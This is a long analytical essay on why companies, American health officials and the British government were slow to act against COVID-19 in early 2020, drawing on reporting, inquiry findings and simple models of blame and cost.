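Twelve days after the cancellation, there was no similar wave of withdrawals from the RSA Conference in San Francisco, a computer security event for about 40,000 people. IBM, AT&T and Verizon had pulled out, Business Insider reports. But only about 1.2% of those expected cancelled, and the conference went ahead in the week that the city declared an emergency. Engadget's *Coronavirus bursts Big Tech's bubble* (2020) reports that one exhibitor used free face masks to attract people to its stand. Everyone in the industry knew by then that a bigger fair had closed over the virus, so leaving could hardly have looked eccentric. But despite the three withdrawals, the remaining companies still had customers to meet there.

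### The grocer with a plan from 2005

H-E-B, a supermarket chain with about 400 stores in Texas and Mexico, began preparing before any of these companies. Texas Monthly's *Inside the Story of How H-E-B Planned for the Pandemic* (2020) made its preparations famous, and other outlets reported some of the missing dates.

- In 2005, the company started work on a pandemic plan because of H5N1 bird flu. It used the plan during the swine flu of 2009 and has revised it many times since, according to Click2Houston (2020).
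- In the second week of January 2020, it began to watch the new virus closely, after hearing from its suppliers how the outbreak was affecting China.
- Later in January, it contacted Chinese retailers to find out what to expect. By March it was asking Italian ones too, as Retail Brew (2020) reports.
- On 2 February, Justen Noakes, the company's director of emergency preparedness, took out the plan and met a handful of department heads in San Antonio. *No Store Did More* (2020) describes how they sat around a table and played through an outbreak in Texas.
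- In the following weeks, it gathered extra supplies and opened an emergency command centre in a warehouse. It also limited the number of shoppers in its stores before other chains did, according to Grocery Dive.

Almost all of this comes from H-E-B's own executives, most of whom spoke after the preparations had begun to look wise, but the dates are consistent. Hot Air's *Inside the story of how H-E-B planned for the pandemic* (2020) reprints a passage in which Noakes gives the dates as the second week of January and 2 February. Someone from the company also dates its first discussions to January in an interview with McCombs School of Business' *Helping Texans Thrive*. Despite its preparations, H-E-B failed to foresee the rush on toilet paper, and its shelves emptied like everyone else's.

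Simulating an epidemic was part of Noakes's job, so he did not have to persuade anyone that it was a reasonable way to spend a day in early February. The company had written the plan years earlier, when nobody's reputation depended on this virus. Department heads could come to the meeting without implying that they expected a pandemic. The plan therefore removed the embarrassment term S. It also made the cost C small, because somebody had already worked out the first steps.

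The cost explanation fits H-E-B just as well. A simulation takes a few people a few hours. A grocer that orders too much tinned food can sell it later, and one with plenty in stock during a panic sells more than its rivals. H-E-B's suppliers also gave it information early. But other large supermarket chains could have made the same calculation, and Retail Brew judged H-E-B to be months ahead of them.

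The swine flu of 2009 gave governments a reason to discount the next WHO alert. H-E-B gained practice by using its plan during that mild pandemic, and it kept the plan instead of concluding that it had overreacted.

### "No handshakes, please"

On 6 February, the researcher Tim Hwang posted a photograph of a sign on the door of Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley investment firm, asking visitors not to shake hands because of the virus. A week later Recode, Vox's technology site, published an article about the sign and the industry's fears. Falkovich wrote in "Seeing the Smoke" that Vox had mocked people in Silicon Valley for worrying. The Recode article has become a standard example of the press punishing people who acted early.

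Calling the article "mocking" seems too strong. Stanford Global Health (2020), which listed the article because it quoted a Stanford infectious disease doctor, summarises it dryly: local officials say the virus is contained for now, but the tech industry is still worrying. Anyone who trusted the officials would have concluded that the industry was overreacting, but that is much milder than ridicule. The Spectator's *Dispatches from the Nerd-Hack war*, which takes the industry's side, calls the piece "rather snide". Balaji Srinivasan, an investor who had already criticised San Francisco for planning a Chinese New Year parade, reacted angrily to the reporter's questions before publication, although according to Bloomberg's *VCs head for cover* (2020) the request for comment was straightforward.

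Others did mock. In a Vice piece about the Recode article, Hannah Smothers joked about "born leaders" in business who were taking matters into their own hands without medical expertise. Falkovich may also have been thinking of other things Vox published. Alexander accused the press in general of mocking people who gave warnings, and he cites a Vox tweet that flatly denied there would be a deadly pandemic. But Vox also published Piper's more worried article of 6 February, which Alexander praised.

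Falkovich said the Recode article contained several factual mistakes about the virus and expert opinion, but he didn't list them. Of the points that can be checked, the weakest is the officials' reassurance. On 28 February, Gil (2020) noted in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) PSA for Startups* that Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, had just reported a patient with no known link to any other case. It was the second such case in California. With so little testing, officials in mid-February could not have known that the virus was contained. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander advised journalists to ask experts how confident they are, as a percentage, and here the answer would have been more useful than the reassurance.

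The no-handshake sign is a fairly good test of embarrassment, because skipping a handshake has almost no drawback except awkwardness. C is close to zero, and S is nearly the whole burden. The firm put up the sign anyway, and Daily Herald's *Tech companies can track your panicky coronavirus searches* confirms that people heckled it. But the benefit was also tiny at that date. Even if the Bay Area, with more than seven million people, had 1,000 undetected infections on 13 February, only about one handshake in 7,000 would have been with an infected person. Companies that put up no sign may have feared ridicule or seen little point in one.

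Gil, an investor, first sent his note privately to founders he knew, and published it after they encouraged him to. In it he described precautions that larger companies had been adopting "quietly". Both the private note and the quiet precautions fit the social-permission explanation, but investors often write to founders in private, and a company that is still working out its policy has other reasons to keep quiet.

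### The first week of March

The large technology companies told their office staff to work from home within a few days of each other, and it matters which of them did so before the local health department advised it.

| Date | Local official advice | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2–3 March | | Twitter and the payments company Square; Google's Dublin office |
| 4 March | Seattle and King County recommend home working where possible | Microsoft, then Amazon, in the Seattle area |
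| 5 March | Santa Clara County advises companies to stop inessential travel and limit gatherings | Google and Salesforce in Seattle; Facebook in the Bay Area |
| 6 March | | Apple in Silicon Valley |

At the start of the week, Twitter and Square "strongly" encouraged their combined workforce of about 9,000 to work from home, Fortune reports. Google told its Dublin office of about 8,000 workers to do the same after one employee reported flu-like symptoms, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google and Twitter tell employees to work from home due to Coronavirus* (2020).

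Most of the others followed official advice within hours. The health department's *New Public Health Recommendations to Slow the Spread of Coronavirus* (2020) came out on 4 March. According to HR Reporter's *Workers in Washington told to keep their distance from each other*, Microsoft cited the county's recommendations in its instruction to staff. By 11 that night GeekWire was reporting that Amazon had changed its plan and done the same. Google was only allowing staff in Seattle to work from home on the evening of the 4th, but by eight the next morning it was asking them to. Facebook gave Santa Clara County's guidance as its reason on the day the county issued it.

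A company is unlikely to decide within a few hours to empty its offices, so some of these companies must have been nearly ready to do it when the advice settled the matter. The advice gave managers an answer to anyone who asked why they were disrupting the business, which is a formal kind of social permission. But new cases were reported at the same time. *Facebook advises Bay Area employees to stay home amid coronavirus concerns* (Abril, 2020) reports that King County had just announced ten more cases, a Facebook contractor in Seattle had tested positive, and Santa Clara County had reached 20 cases. Facebook would probably have closed its Seattle office that week whatever the county advised.

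### Cheap steps, rules and job titles

Companies took precautions roughly in order of cost. Business Insider's *Google, Facebook, Amazon Ask Employees to Stay Away From HQs* describes technology companies taking easily reversed steps before they sent anyone home, such as banning inessential travel, withdrawing from conferences and stopping in-person job interviews. Apple followed the same pattern on 6 March, when, according to Fortune, it let its engineers work from home but kept its Bay Area shops open with fewer classes than usual. The managers in charge of both had the same information about the virus and presumably the same fear of looking silly, but closing the shops would have cost more than sending the engineers home.

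Both counties asked employers to change how they worked but wanted schools to stay open, partly because closing them would be hard on working parents.

Most of these companies could also point to a procedure or official advice. Ericsson had its risk assessment, Microsoft and Facebook had the county's advice, and H-E-B had a director of emergency preparedness and a plan it had been using for a month by 5 March. Where companies had nothing of the kind, managers improvised. The New York Times' *Workplace vs. Coronavirus* (2020) reported on 5 March that frightened Facebook employees were inundating the company with questions, and its headline quoted someone as saying that no one had a playbook for this.

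The bold individuals are harder to connect to what companies did. Srinivasan warned loudly and early, but none of the large companies mentioned him or anyone like him when they announced their decisions. This is weak evidence that such warnings had no influence, because an executive alarmed by something on Twitter would be unlikely to say so in a press release and could cite a "risk assessment" instead. Twitter and Square are the most likely exception. Jack Dorsey ran both companies, and both acted before the counties did, so his judgment alone may have been enough.

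Some workers could work from home only if their company let them log in remotely. In *Coronavirus divides tech workers into the 'worthy' and 'unworthy' sick*, the Guardian interviewed a Google contract worker named Borden, whose team did all its work on computers. Nearly all of Google's own employees had gone home, but the company did not let Borden's team log in from outside the office. Its members could come in and risk infection, or stay away without pay.

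## American health officials and the Seattle laboratory that tested without approval

In February 2020, Helen Chu, an infectious disease doctor in Seattle, had thousands of stored nasal swabs and a test that could show whether the coronavirus was spreading in her city. She told officials she was worried, but she had no legal permission to use the test for that purpose. American laboratories and health officials spent much of that month waiting for approval, usually from regulators or politicians rather than their peers.

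### The swabs in Seattle

Chu helped lead the Seattle Flu Study, which collected swabs from people with respiratory symptoms around Puget Sound. On 20 January, Washington State reported the first known American case, a man from just north of Seattle who had been to Wuhan. State officials soon began discussing with the study team whether it could test its swabs for the virus.

The volunteers had agreed to take part in research, but not to let the team share their results with a health department. The team's laboratories also lacked the certificate that American law requires before a laboratory may give patients their results. According to GeekWire, the team could use its findings for research but not for diagnosis.

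In *The New York Times*, Fink and Baker (2020) describe weeks of requests. On 10 February, a former CDC official at the foundation that funded the study asked the leaders of the CDC's coronavirus response for help. Washington's state epidemiologist, Scott Lindquist, also asked for help. On 16 February, a CDC officer replied that the team would have to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests. The FDA said it couldn't approve a laboratory without the certificate, which came from a third agency and could take months.

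On 25 February, the team began testing anyway. The University of Washington dates the team's first positive result to 27 February. The swab came from a teenage boy who had not travelled and had no link to any known case. The rules allowed the researchers to keep the result to themselves, but they told local health officials. The state laboratory confirmed the result the next morning, and officials reached the boy just after he walked into school. Later that day, federal officials told Chu on a conference call to stop testing, a message Lindquist remembered as "cease and desist".

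A day later they partly relented and let the team test new swabs from volunteers who signed a new consent form, but not the thousands it had already collected. In the first days of March, the university's ethics board decided that it would be unethical not to test and report, and the team started testing its stored swabs. On 9 March, state regulators told it to stop again until it had the certificate. By then it had tested 2,353 people who had enrolled online since the start of the year and found 25 infections. Only seven of those 25 people had sought medical care, so testing only patients would have missed most of them.

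A lack of authority was almost all that held Chu's team back. The team said openly that the danger was real, asked for permission to test, and eventually tested without it. But the refusals probably delayed the discovery of the outbreak by less than the dates suggest. The oldest infected swab the team had found by 10 March dated from 20 February, so permission on 10 February might have revealed the outbreak about a week earlier, rather than 17 days. With infections doubling every five days, a week's delay still meant 2.6 times as many infections.

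The result also changed what other officials did. Bedford, Greninger and colleagues' *Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 in Washington state* (2020) describes how the team sequenced the teenager's virus on 29 February and shared the results at once, after which Seattle and the state quickly brought in social distancing. Four days later, King County advised people to work from home. Since these officials moved so fast, a lack of evidence had probably held them back more than a lack of courage.

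### An emergency rule that slowed down testing

Hospital laboratories in the United States can normally design and use their own tests with little federal oversight. That changed on 31 January, when Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, declared a public health emergency. The declaration allowed the FDA to authorise manufacturers' new drugs and tests much faster than through its usual review, which can take a year or more. But it also required hospitals to wait for this emergency authorisation before using tests they had designed themselves.

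To apply for FDA authorisation, a laboratory had to try its test on five samples known to contain the virus, at a time when hardly any hospital had seen a patient. One doctor in Illinois had to get the virus's genetic material from a laboratory in Europe. Shear, Goodnough and colleagues (2020) reported in a later *New York Times* investigation that Stanford had a working test by February but didn't apply because its staff thought the rules were too strict. The FDA pointed out that it had authorised two tests within 24 hours of receiving a complete application, but for most laboratories the slow part was completing the application.

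The CDC's own test looked for three short stretches of the virus's genome. When state laboratories tried the kits in early February, the third part gave inconclusive results. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) describes a laboratory of two or three scientists that asked for about 20 more people and got about 13, some of them part-time. Because space was short, a second laboratory made copies of viral material in the same place as the ingredients meant to detect it. It normally kept the two apart because a trace of one can contaminate the other. The inspectors could not rule out contamination.

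The CDC sent out the kits before it had finished checking them. According to KQED's *CDC Report*, an internal review found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and released it anyway. Staff told the inspectors about daily pressure to produce a test, whatever the consequences. So people who were rushing, rather than waiting to see what others would do, caused the most damaging technical failure of the month.

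By the middle of February, the United States was testing about 100 samples a day, nearly all from people who had been to China or had met a known patient. WHO had by then sent 250,000 German-designed tests to 70 laboratories around the world. The CDC gave little thought to using them, partly because its own test still worked in its own laboratory.

The rule on hospital tests was a real legal obstacle, but it lasted four weeks because the officials who could remove it weren't worried enough to try. It proved easy to change once somebody senior wanted to change it. On 24 February, the association of public health laboratories asked the FDA to let its members make their own tests, and two days later the FDA's commissioner replied that they were welcome to apply. The same day, Fauci complained to Azar's chief of staff, who got the agency heads on a call the next day and told them that nobody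 could leave until they had solved the problem. On 29 February, the FDA let certified laboratories start testing before it had approved their tests. Members of the White House task force recalled that until then they had usually spent five or ten minutes of a meeting on testing.

### The warning of 25 February

Messonnier's briefing reflected a change of mind among federal health officials. On 21 February, the task force rehearsed a serious epidemic and concluded that the country would soon need to close schools and cancel large gatherings. Robert Kadlec, who ran the exercise, and his colleagues planned to present this conclusion to President Donald Trump when he returned from India, then start preparing the public, but Messonnier spoke while Trump was still on his way home.

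She warned that "disruption to everyday life may be severe". According to the CDC transcript, she told parents to ask about online teaching, suggested that businesses replace meetings with video calls, and said that towns might have to cancel mass gatherings. These measures came from the CDC's 2017 guidelines for an influenza pandemic. She hoped people would later feel they had prepared too much.

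American shares fell by about 3% that day, but they had fallen slightly more the day before, when the news was about Italy, so Messonnier can't have been the main cause. Lipton, Sanger and colleagues (2020), also of *The New York Times*, nevertheless report that Trump watched the market on the flight home and called Azar after landing to complain that she had scared people unnecessarily. Azar had already softened her message, stressing that she had only said what disruption "might" involve. The White House cancelled the meeting about social distancing and instead held a news conference, where Trump put Vice President Mike Pence in charge. From then on, Fauci and the other health officials had to coordinate their public statements through Pence's office.

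Trump announced national social distancing guidelines on 16 March. Confirmed American cases had risen from 15 on 26 February to 4,226 by then, although much of the rise came from better testing.

By the end of January, Trump's officials plainly lacked social permission to raise the alarm. When Azar warned Trump on 30 January that the virus might cause a pandemic, Trump told him to stop panicking. Peter Navarro, the president's trade adviser, wrote a memo that week saying the virus could kill half a million people, and Trump was unhappy that Navarro had put it in writing.

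However, this was not pluralistic ignorance, because after the exercise of 21 February the leading health officials knew that their colleagues were worried too. Knowing this didn't help them, since they needed Trump's consent. Trump had motives besides wanting to look calm. He said the virus would go away in the warmth of April, which he may have believed, and he was counting on a strong economy for his re-election.

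### The Red Dawn emails

Outside the official meetings, a group of doctors and officials had been exchanging warnings by email since January. They called the exchange "Red Dawn", after a 1984 film about Americans who resist a foreign invasion. Its most persistent writer was Carter Mecher, a physician at the Department of Veterans Affairs. According to ABC News' *As coronavirus threatened invasion, a new 'Red Dawn' team tried to save America*, several members had helped write the national pandemic plan in the 2000s. The emails reached 25 federal officials at various times.

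On 28 January, Mecher wrote that the outbreak was going to be bad "any way you cut it". He reminded the others that they had made fun of him for "screaming to close the schools", and said he now wanted to close the universities too. The teasing was friendly and evidently didn't stop him from speaking up. In February, another member, James Lawler, told a reception of hospital executives to expect 96 million American infections and as many as 480,000 deaths, and the room went quiet. On 25 February, Mecher shared a chart projecting up to 1.7 million deaths, according to the watchdog group American Oversight.

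The group's best new evidence came from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined off Japan with about 3,700 people on board. In a little over two weeks, 691 of them tested positive, including passengers who had stayed in their cabins and many who had no symptoms. Kadlec learned about symptomless spread from the emails. On 23 February, a researcher described a 20-year-old woman who had infected five relatives without ever feeling ill. Kadlec wrote back to ask whether this was true, because it would leave a huge hole in the government's screening.

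One email exchange is direct evidence of a fear of looking foolish. Matthew Hepburn, an army infectious disease expert, wrote that he was trying not "to overreact and damage credibility". He proposed treating the virus as the next pandemic for the time being and scaling back if it faded. Such a fear can be practical as well as vain, because an adviser who raises a false alarm may be ignored the next time. But the people on the email list were already convinced of the threat, and few of them had the authority to order closures. Fauci, who received at least one of the emails, said he "didn't pay that much attention" to them.

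### Philadelphia and St Louis

The group's case for closing early rested partly on the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed at least half a million Americans. Mecher had studied it himself. He and Richard Hatchett, who was also on the email list, were among the authors of a 2007 paper that compared 17 American cities. Hatchett told Scientific American that the conventional wisdom had been that the measures of 1918 hadn't worked. The paper's most famous comparison suggested that they had:

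| | Philadelphia | St Louis |
|---|---|---|
| First reported civilian cases | 17 September | 5 October |
| City closes schools and other gathering places | 3 October | 7 October |
| Days between the two | 16 | 2 |
| Highest weekly excess deaths per 100,000 people while the closures lasted | 257 | 31 |
| Total excess deaths per 100,000, to late December | 719 | 347 |

Philadelphia also held a huge parade on 28 September, 11 days after its first cases. Its response was 14 days slower than St Louis's, which gave the epidemic time to double three to five more times and become 8 to 32 times as large. While the closures lasted, Philadelphia's worst week was eight times as deadly as St Louis's, but its total death rate was only twice as high, partly because St Louis relaxed its measures and then had a second wave with a higher peak than the first. The effect was weaker across all 17 cities. Those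 that took several measures early had peaks about half as high as the others, but their total deaths were only about 20% lower, and the difference in total deaths could be due to chance.

St Louis closed four days after Philadelphia, but at an earlier point in its own epidemic. Its officials had already seen the disease fill hospitals in the east. The comparison is therefore good evidence for closing early, but St Louis did not act before others had shown that closing was acceptable.

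People also changed their behaviour without orders. Bootsma and Ferguson's *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic* (2007) estimates that the most effective cities cut transmission by up to 30–50%, but also that people reduced their contacts on their own when deaths were high. A critic in CIDRAP's *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* objected that nobody would ever know what people had actually done. Hatchett replied that the outcome mattered more than whether orders or private caution had produced it. That is a fair answer to whether closures are associated with fewer deaths, but a less satisfactory one for predicting what happens if a mayor closes a city before its people are frightened.

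*Early COVID-19 Interventions Failed to Replicate 1918 St. Louis vs. Philadelphia Outcomes* looks for a similar contrast in 2020 among New York, Florida, Texas and California, but all four took very similar measures, so none was an obvious counterpart to Philadelphia.

### Local officials who moved first

Some local governments acted while the White House was still reassuring people.

| Date | Action | Known cases there |
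|---|---|---|
| 10 February | Santa Clara County declares a local health emergency | 2 |
| 25 February | San Francisco declares an emergency | 0 |
| 3 March | Ohio's governor and the mayor of Columbus bar most spectators from a large sports festival | 0 |
| 12 March | Ohio announces that it will close all its schools | 5 |
| 16 March | Six Bay Area counties and the city of Berkeley order people to stay at home | Under 300 |

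Santa Clara County and San Francisco gave up little by declaring emergencies. A declaration makes it easier to move staff and claim money, but it doesn't close anything, and the mobile phone industry had cancelled its fair in Barcelona before San Francisco made its declaration. Even so, Santa Clara's declaration looks better justified in hindsight, because the county found in April that a resident who died on 6 February had had the virus.

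Ohio's actions were more expensive. Governor Mike DeWine kept most visitors out of the sports festival, which usually drew about 200,000 people to Columbus, before the state had a confirmed case. When he announced the school closures, his health director, Amy Acton, estimated that more than 100,000 people in Ohio already had the virus. That was probably far too high, but she was right that the five confirmed cases were a poor guide to the real number. DeWine and Acton had the same poor tests as everyone else and decided not to wait for better ones.

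The Bay Area's order, which took effect on 17 March, was the first of its kind in the country and covered nearly seven million people. Each health officer had the legal power to act alone, without asking the governor, but they drafted the order together over a few days and announced it on the same afternoon. Testing in the Bay Area stayed limited until the end of April, according to *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*.

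Acting together made the decision safer for each of them. Suppose a health officer expects blame B for closing a county needlessly and blame G for leaving it open when the epidemic comes. If p is the probability that it comes, closing brings less expected blame when (1 − p)B is smaller than pG, which means when p is above

B/(B + G).

With invented figures:

| The officer's position | B | G | Closes if p is above |
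|---|---|---|---|
| First, and alone | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Together with six others | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Last, after all the neighbours have closed | 1 | 9 | 10% |

An officer who puts the probability at 60% would not close alone but would sign a joint order. Because nobody has to go first, the group avoids the problem in Granovetter's riot example, where one person's absence can keep the others from joining. Once the neighbours have closed, an officer who stays open has more to explain than those who closed.

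The joint order doesn't prove that fear of blame had held the officers back, because acting together also made the closure more effective. Many people in the Bay Area live in one county and work in another, and if one county had closed its bars alone, some customers would have gone to bars in the next county. Sharing the decision didn't protect Sara Cody, Santa Clara's health officer, who received threats and needed police protection. In Ohio, armed protesters came to the home of Acton, the public face of the closures there, and she resigned as health director in June.

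### What a week was worth

In May 2020, researchers at Columbia University estimated how many deaths earlier action would have prevented. They simulated the epidemic in all 3,142 American counties, with people commuting between them, and adjusted the model daily to match reported cases and deaths. They used this to estimate how quickly the virus was spreading in each place before and after people began to keep apart in mid-March. They then reran the simulation with the changes that followed 15 March happening one or two weeks earlier.

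| Same changes, but earlier by | Deaths averted by 3 May, whole country | Deaths averted by 3 May, New York area |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 35,287 (54%) | 18,543 (86%) |
| Two weeks | 58,332 (89%) | 21,319 (98%) |

The national one-week figure has a 95% range of about 28,000 to 42,000. The published version of the study put the two-week figure slightly higher, at more than 59,000, according to Lab Manager's *59,000 US Lives May Have Been Saved If Social Distancing Were Implemented Earlier*. Acting one week earlier would have helped New York most because the virus was spreading fastest there. A week's difference can cut deaths by 86% only if the epidemic is doubling about every two and a half days.

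The model's arithmetic is sound, but three assumptions make the result look more certain than it is. The model treats school closures, stay-at-home orders and private caution as one package. Reviewers in Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* thought this limited its usefulness. The model also ends on 3 May, so someone who avoided the virus that spring but caught it and died the following winter would count as saved. Finally, it assumes that Americans would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. On 8 March, the country had recorded fewer than 30 deaths, most of them around Seattle. If people stay at home partly because they see others dying, as they seem to have done in 1918, an order that week would have achieved less.

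*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* points to a smaller effect, although it measures when cases and deaths peaked rather than how many lives were saved. The date of an order shifted the peak by only about a day, but regions that were especially late took much longer to reach it. The Columbia figures are best read as an upper estimate of what officials could have achieved by acting earlier. Even half of the one-week figure would be more than 17,000 lives.

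### Why the agencies were calm

Until about 21 February, most of the federal delay seems to have come from what officials believed. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told ABC News that the first cases had lulled him. His agency had traced some 850 contacts of the dozen travellers who brought the virus from China and found only two infections, both in spouses. If each traveller had infected 1.4 to 2.5 people, as WHO's early estimate suggested, there should have been 17 to 30. A reasonable person could have concluded that the virus spread poorly outside China.

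That conclusion was wrong partly because most infected people infect nobody, while a few infect many, and partly because doctors had isolated these patients quickly. In July, Fauci still thought it had been reasonable to call the risk low when there were 13 known cases. Relying on that number was less reasonable when most states had no working test. Jeffrey Duchin, the health officer for Seattle and King County, thought the country's top place in the preparedness ranking might also have falsely reassured officials.

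After 21 February, the leading federal health officials no longer had this excuse, but national guidelines took another 24 days. They spent most of that time persuading the president or waiting for him. A braver official might have spoken out, as Messonnier did, but the White House responded to her by taking control of what her colleagues could say.

Fear of standing out explains less of the delay. It appears in Hepburn's worry about his credibility and perhaps in the Bay Area officers' choice to sign together, but it is hard to find more than a few days of delay that only this fear can explain. It may have done more harm earlier, by making officials slow to look for evidence that would have obliged them to raise the alarm. The people who looked hardest, in Chu's laboratory and on Mecher's email list, had to wait for others who had the authority to act but weren't yet convinced.

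## The British government from January to the lockdown of 23 March

Unlike Helen Chu's laboratory in Seattle, British ministers had the legal power to act, and their senior scientists briefed the prime minister in person. The government still didn't order people to stay at home until 23 March. Fear of speaking out explains some of the delay, but most of the people involved seem to have sincerely believed in a plan that was wrong.

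On 20 November 2025, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett published its findings on these decisions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* concludes that the country's four governments did "too little, too late". The Inquiry heard 166 witnesses and, according to the Institute for Government's *Five things we learned from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry report*, made the government hand over private messages it had gone to court to withhold. These messages help show whether people were more worried in private than in public.

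### A plan written for flu

Britain's pandemic plan, written in 2011 for influenza, assumed that nobody could stop a new flu virus from spreading, so the government's task was to limit the damage. The Institute for Government notes that civil servants should have recognised sooner that this approach was inadequate for COVID-19.

In January, the government's pandemic plan mainly reassured people. On the 25th, Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's most influential adviser, texted the health secretary, Matt Hancock, to ask how well the country had prepared for something like Ebola or a flu pandemic. Hancock replied that there were full plans, which were regularly updated. Cummings read the exchange to two committees of MPs in May 2021, at a hearing published as *Coronavirus: Lessons learnt*, and apologised for not following it up. He had often written in favour of using "red teams" to attack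 plans, and was running them on other subjects at the time.

COBR is the committee of ministers and officials that handles national emergencies, and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives it scientific advice.

| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | SAGE first meets about the virus |
| 24 January | COBR first meets about it, with Hancock in the chair |
| 2 March | Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chairs COBR on the virus for the first time |
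| 12 March | The government tells people with symptoms to stay at home |
| 13 March | SAGE realises that the virus is spreading much faster than it had thought |
| 16 March | The government advises everyone to keep apart, and whole households to quarantine if one member has symptoms |
| 20 March | The government orders pubs and restaurants to close |
| 23 March | Johnson announces the lockdown |

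In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett called February "a lost month". The Independent Panel had used the same phrase for the whole world in 2021. All four UK governments knew that, in what officials called the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population might catch the virus. In a country of 67 million, that would mean more than 500,000 deaths if about 1% of those infected died.

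Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, explains that a reasonable worst case is the worst that could realistically happen if nobody did anything about it. It isn't a forecast, and the term doesn't indicate how likely the outcome is. Cummings recalled that people in government at first took it to mean something that wouldn't really happen. On about 2 March, officials told him it had a 20% chance of happening. By 13 March, scientists were calling it their central planning assumption.

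By Cummings's account, the government had no plan for a lockdown in mid-March. A 20% chance of 500,000 deaths is an expected toll of 100,000, and even a 5% chance would have justified drafting the rules. A few officials could have done this in some days, privately and without committing anyone to a lockdown. Neither the work involved nor fear of embarrassment therefore explains the lack of a plan well. It is easier to explain if the government thought the disaster wouldn't happen.

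Johnson appears to have believed that the virus was not a serious threat. He let Hancock chair five COBR meetings, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February school holiday, according to The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association. Hallett thinks Johnson should have taken the chair by 18 February at the latest, though that might not have helped. Cummings told MPs that Johnson regarded the virus as a scare story and a new swine flu, and that officials preferred to keep him away from COBR in case he told everybody not to worry. Cummings had fallen out with Johnson by then and had reason to make him look bad, but the Inquiry also found that Johnson failed to see the urgency partly because he was optimistic that the virus would amount to nothing. His private remarks were at least as calm as his public ones, as we would expect if he believed what he said in public.

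Other politicians also paid little attention. Mark Logan, an MP who questioned Cummings, recalled that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had held a meeting about the virus in Parliament on 11 February. All 650 MPs were invited, and at most 20 came. MPs risked no embarrassment by going, so most of those who stayed away were probably not very worried.

### One peak or two

Intelligent people could accept the reasoning behind the official plan. An epidemic shrinks on its own once enough people are immune, a state called herd immunity. In the simplest model, the share who must be immune is 1 − 1/R, where R is the number of people each infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. For an R of 2.5, the top of WHO's early range of estimates, that share is 60%.

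According to Cummings, officials were certain that there would be no vaccine in 2020. They concluded that the virus would spread until the country reached herd immunity, and that the government could only influence when that happened. They thought moderate measures would slow the epidemic and lower its peak, and that it would be over by September. Stopping the virus altogether, as China had, would only postpone the peak to the winter, when hospitals are busiest. They expected Taiwan and Singapore to have second peaks later.

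The plan's supporters could take the virus seriously and still oppose a lockdown, because they believed that a lockdown in March would lead to more deaths in December.

Neither future they imagined happened. Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. At the start of that month, the share of people with antibodies ranged from 7.9% in the south-west of England to 22.5% in London, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2021), so the country was still far from herd immunity after nine months.

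The plan also depended on having time. Cummings said that official graphs put the peak in June, about 12 weeks away, and that some still showed this a week after the lockdown began. With little testing, the advisers had underestimated both how many people had the virus and how fast it was spreading. Together, these errors can make officials greatly overestimate how much time they have. Suppose hospitals will fill up when there are 100 times as many infections as officials think there are today. If infections double every five days, that will take 33 days. If there are really four times as many infections as officials think, and they double every three days, it will take only 14 days.

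Johnson may not have understood how quickly the time to act would run out. Hallett quotes a private note from July 2020 in which Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote that the prime minister had struggled with the whole concept of doubling times. People who get Falkovich's lily-pad puzzle wrong have the same difficulty.

### Cummings and the emergency string

Cummings told the MPs that the Western world had failed "to see the smoke" in January. The phrase recalls the title of Falkovich's essay, "Seeing the Smoke", which came out on 27 February. But some of Cummings's contacts had already begun to warn him around 25 February, saying that they were buying supplies and that there would have to be a lockdown. Even if the essay helped to persuade him, he did not act at once. He attended a SAGE meeting on 5 March and did not tell Johnson that SAGE's advice was wrong.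 He first pressed for a change of course on the night of 11 March.

The brothers Ben and Marc Warner did much to change Dominic Cummings's mind. Ben, a physicist, worked for Cummings in Downing Street and went to SAGE meetings on his behalf. Marc was helping the health service with its data. On 7 March, they told Cummings that the official plan might be mad and that somebody should start thinking about an alternative.

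On 12 March, the government's most senior civil servant, Mark Sedwill, suggested that Johnson go on television and compare the plan to chickenpox parties, where parents let their children catch the disease on purpose. Ben Warner replied that chickenpox wasn't spreading exponentially and killing hundreds of thousands of people. Cummings remembered a sense of shock in the room. The same day, Downing Street was dealing with an American request to join a bombing campaign and a newspaper story about Johnson's dog.

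That night the Warners told Cummings that the country was heading for catastrophe. On the 13th, Ben Warner spoke to Vallance, who said he was extremely concerned too. That evening, Cummings and Warner were sketching a "plan B" on a whiteboard when Helen MacNamara, the deputy cabinet secretary, came in to say that she had just learned there was no real plan and that she expected thousands of deaths. On the morning of the 14th, they showed Johnson that the epidemic would overwhelm the hospitals within weeks, and told him he would have to lock down as soon as somebody could work out how.

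Within about a day, several senior people discovered that they shared the same fear. This looks like the end of pluralistic ignorance, and it is the best sign in the British case that people had been hiding their worry. But 13 March was also the day the advisers realised how far the virus had spread. Vallance and MacNamara may have been alarmed by what they had just learned, rather than waiting for someone else to admit alarm first.

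Cummings said that he had been frightened of pulling "a massive emergency string" and being wrong. He was afraid of persuading Johnson to make a lethal mistake, not of looking silly. People he trusted were telling him that the alternative to the official plan would be five times worse in the winter. Suppose following a bad official plan would cause X deaths, and abandoning a good one would cause 5X. If q is the probability that the plan is bad, abandoning it saves lives on average only when qX is greater than (1 − q)5X, which means q is above 5/6, or 83%. Someone who thought the plan had a 50% chance of being bad should therefore have followed it.

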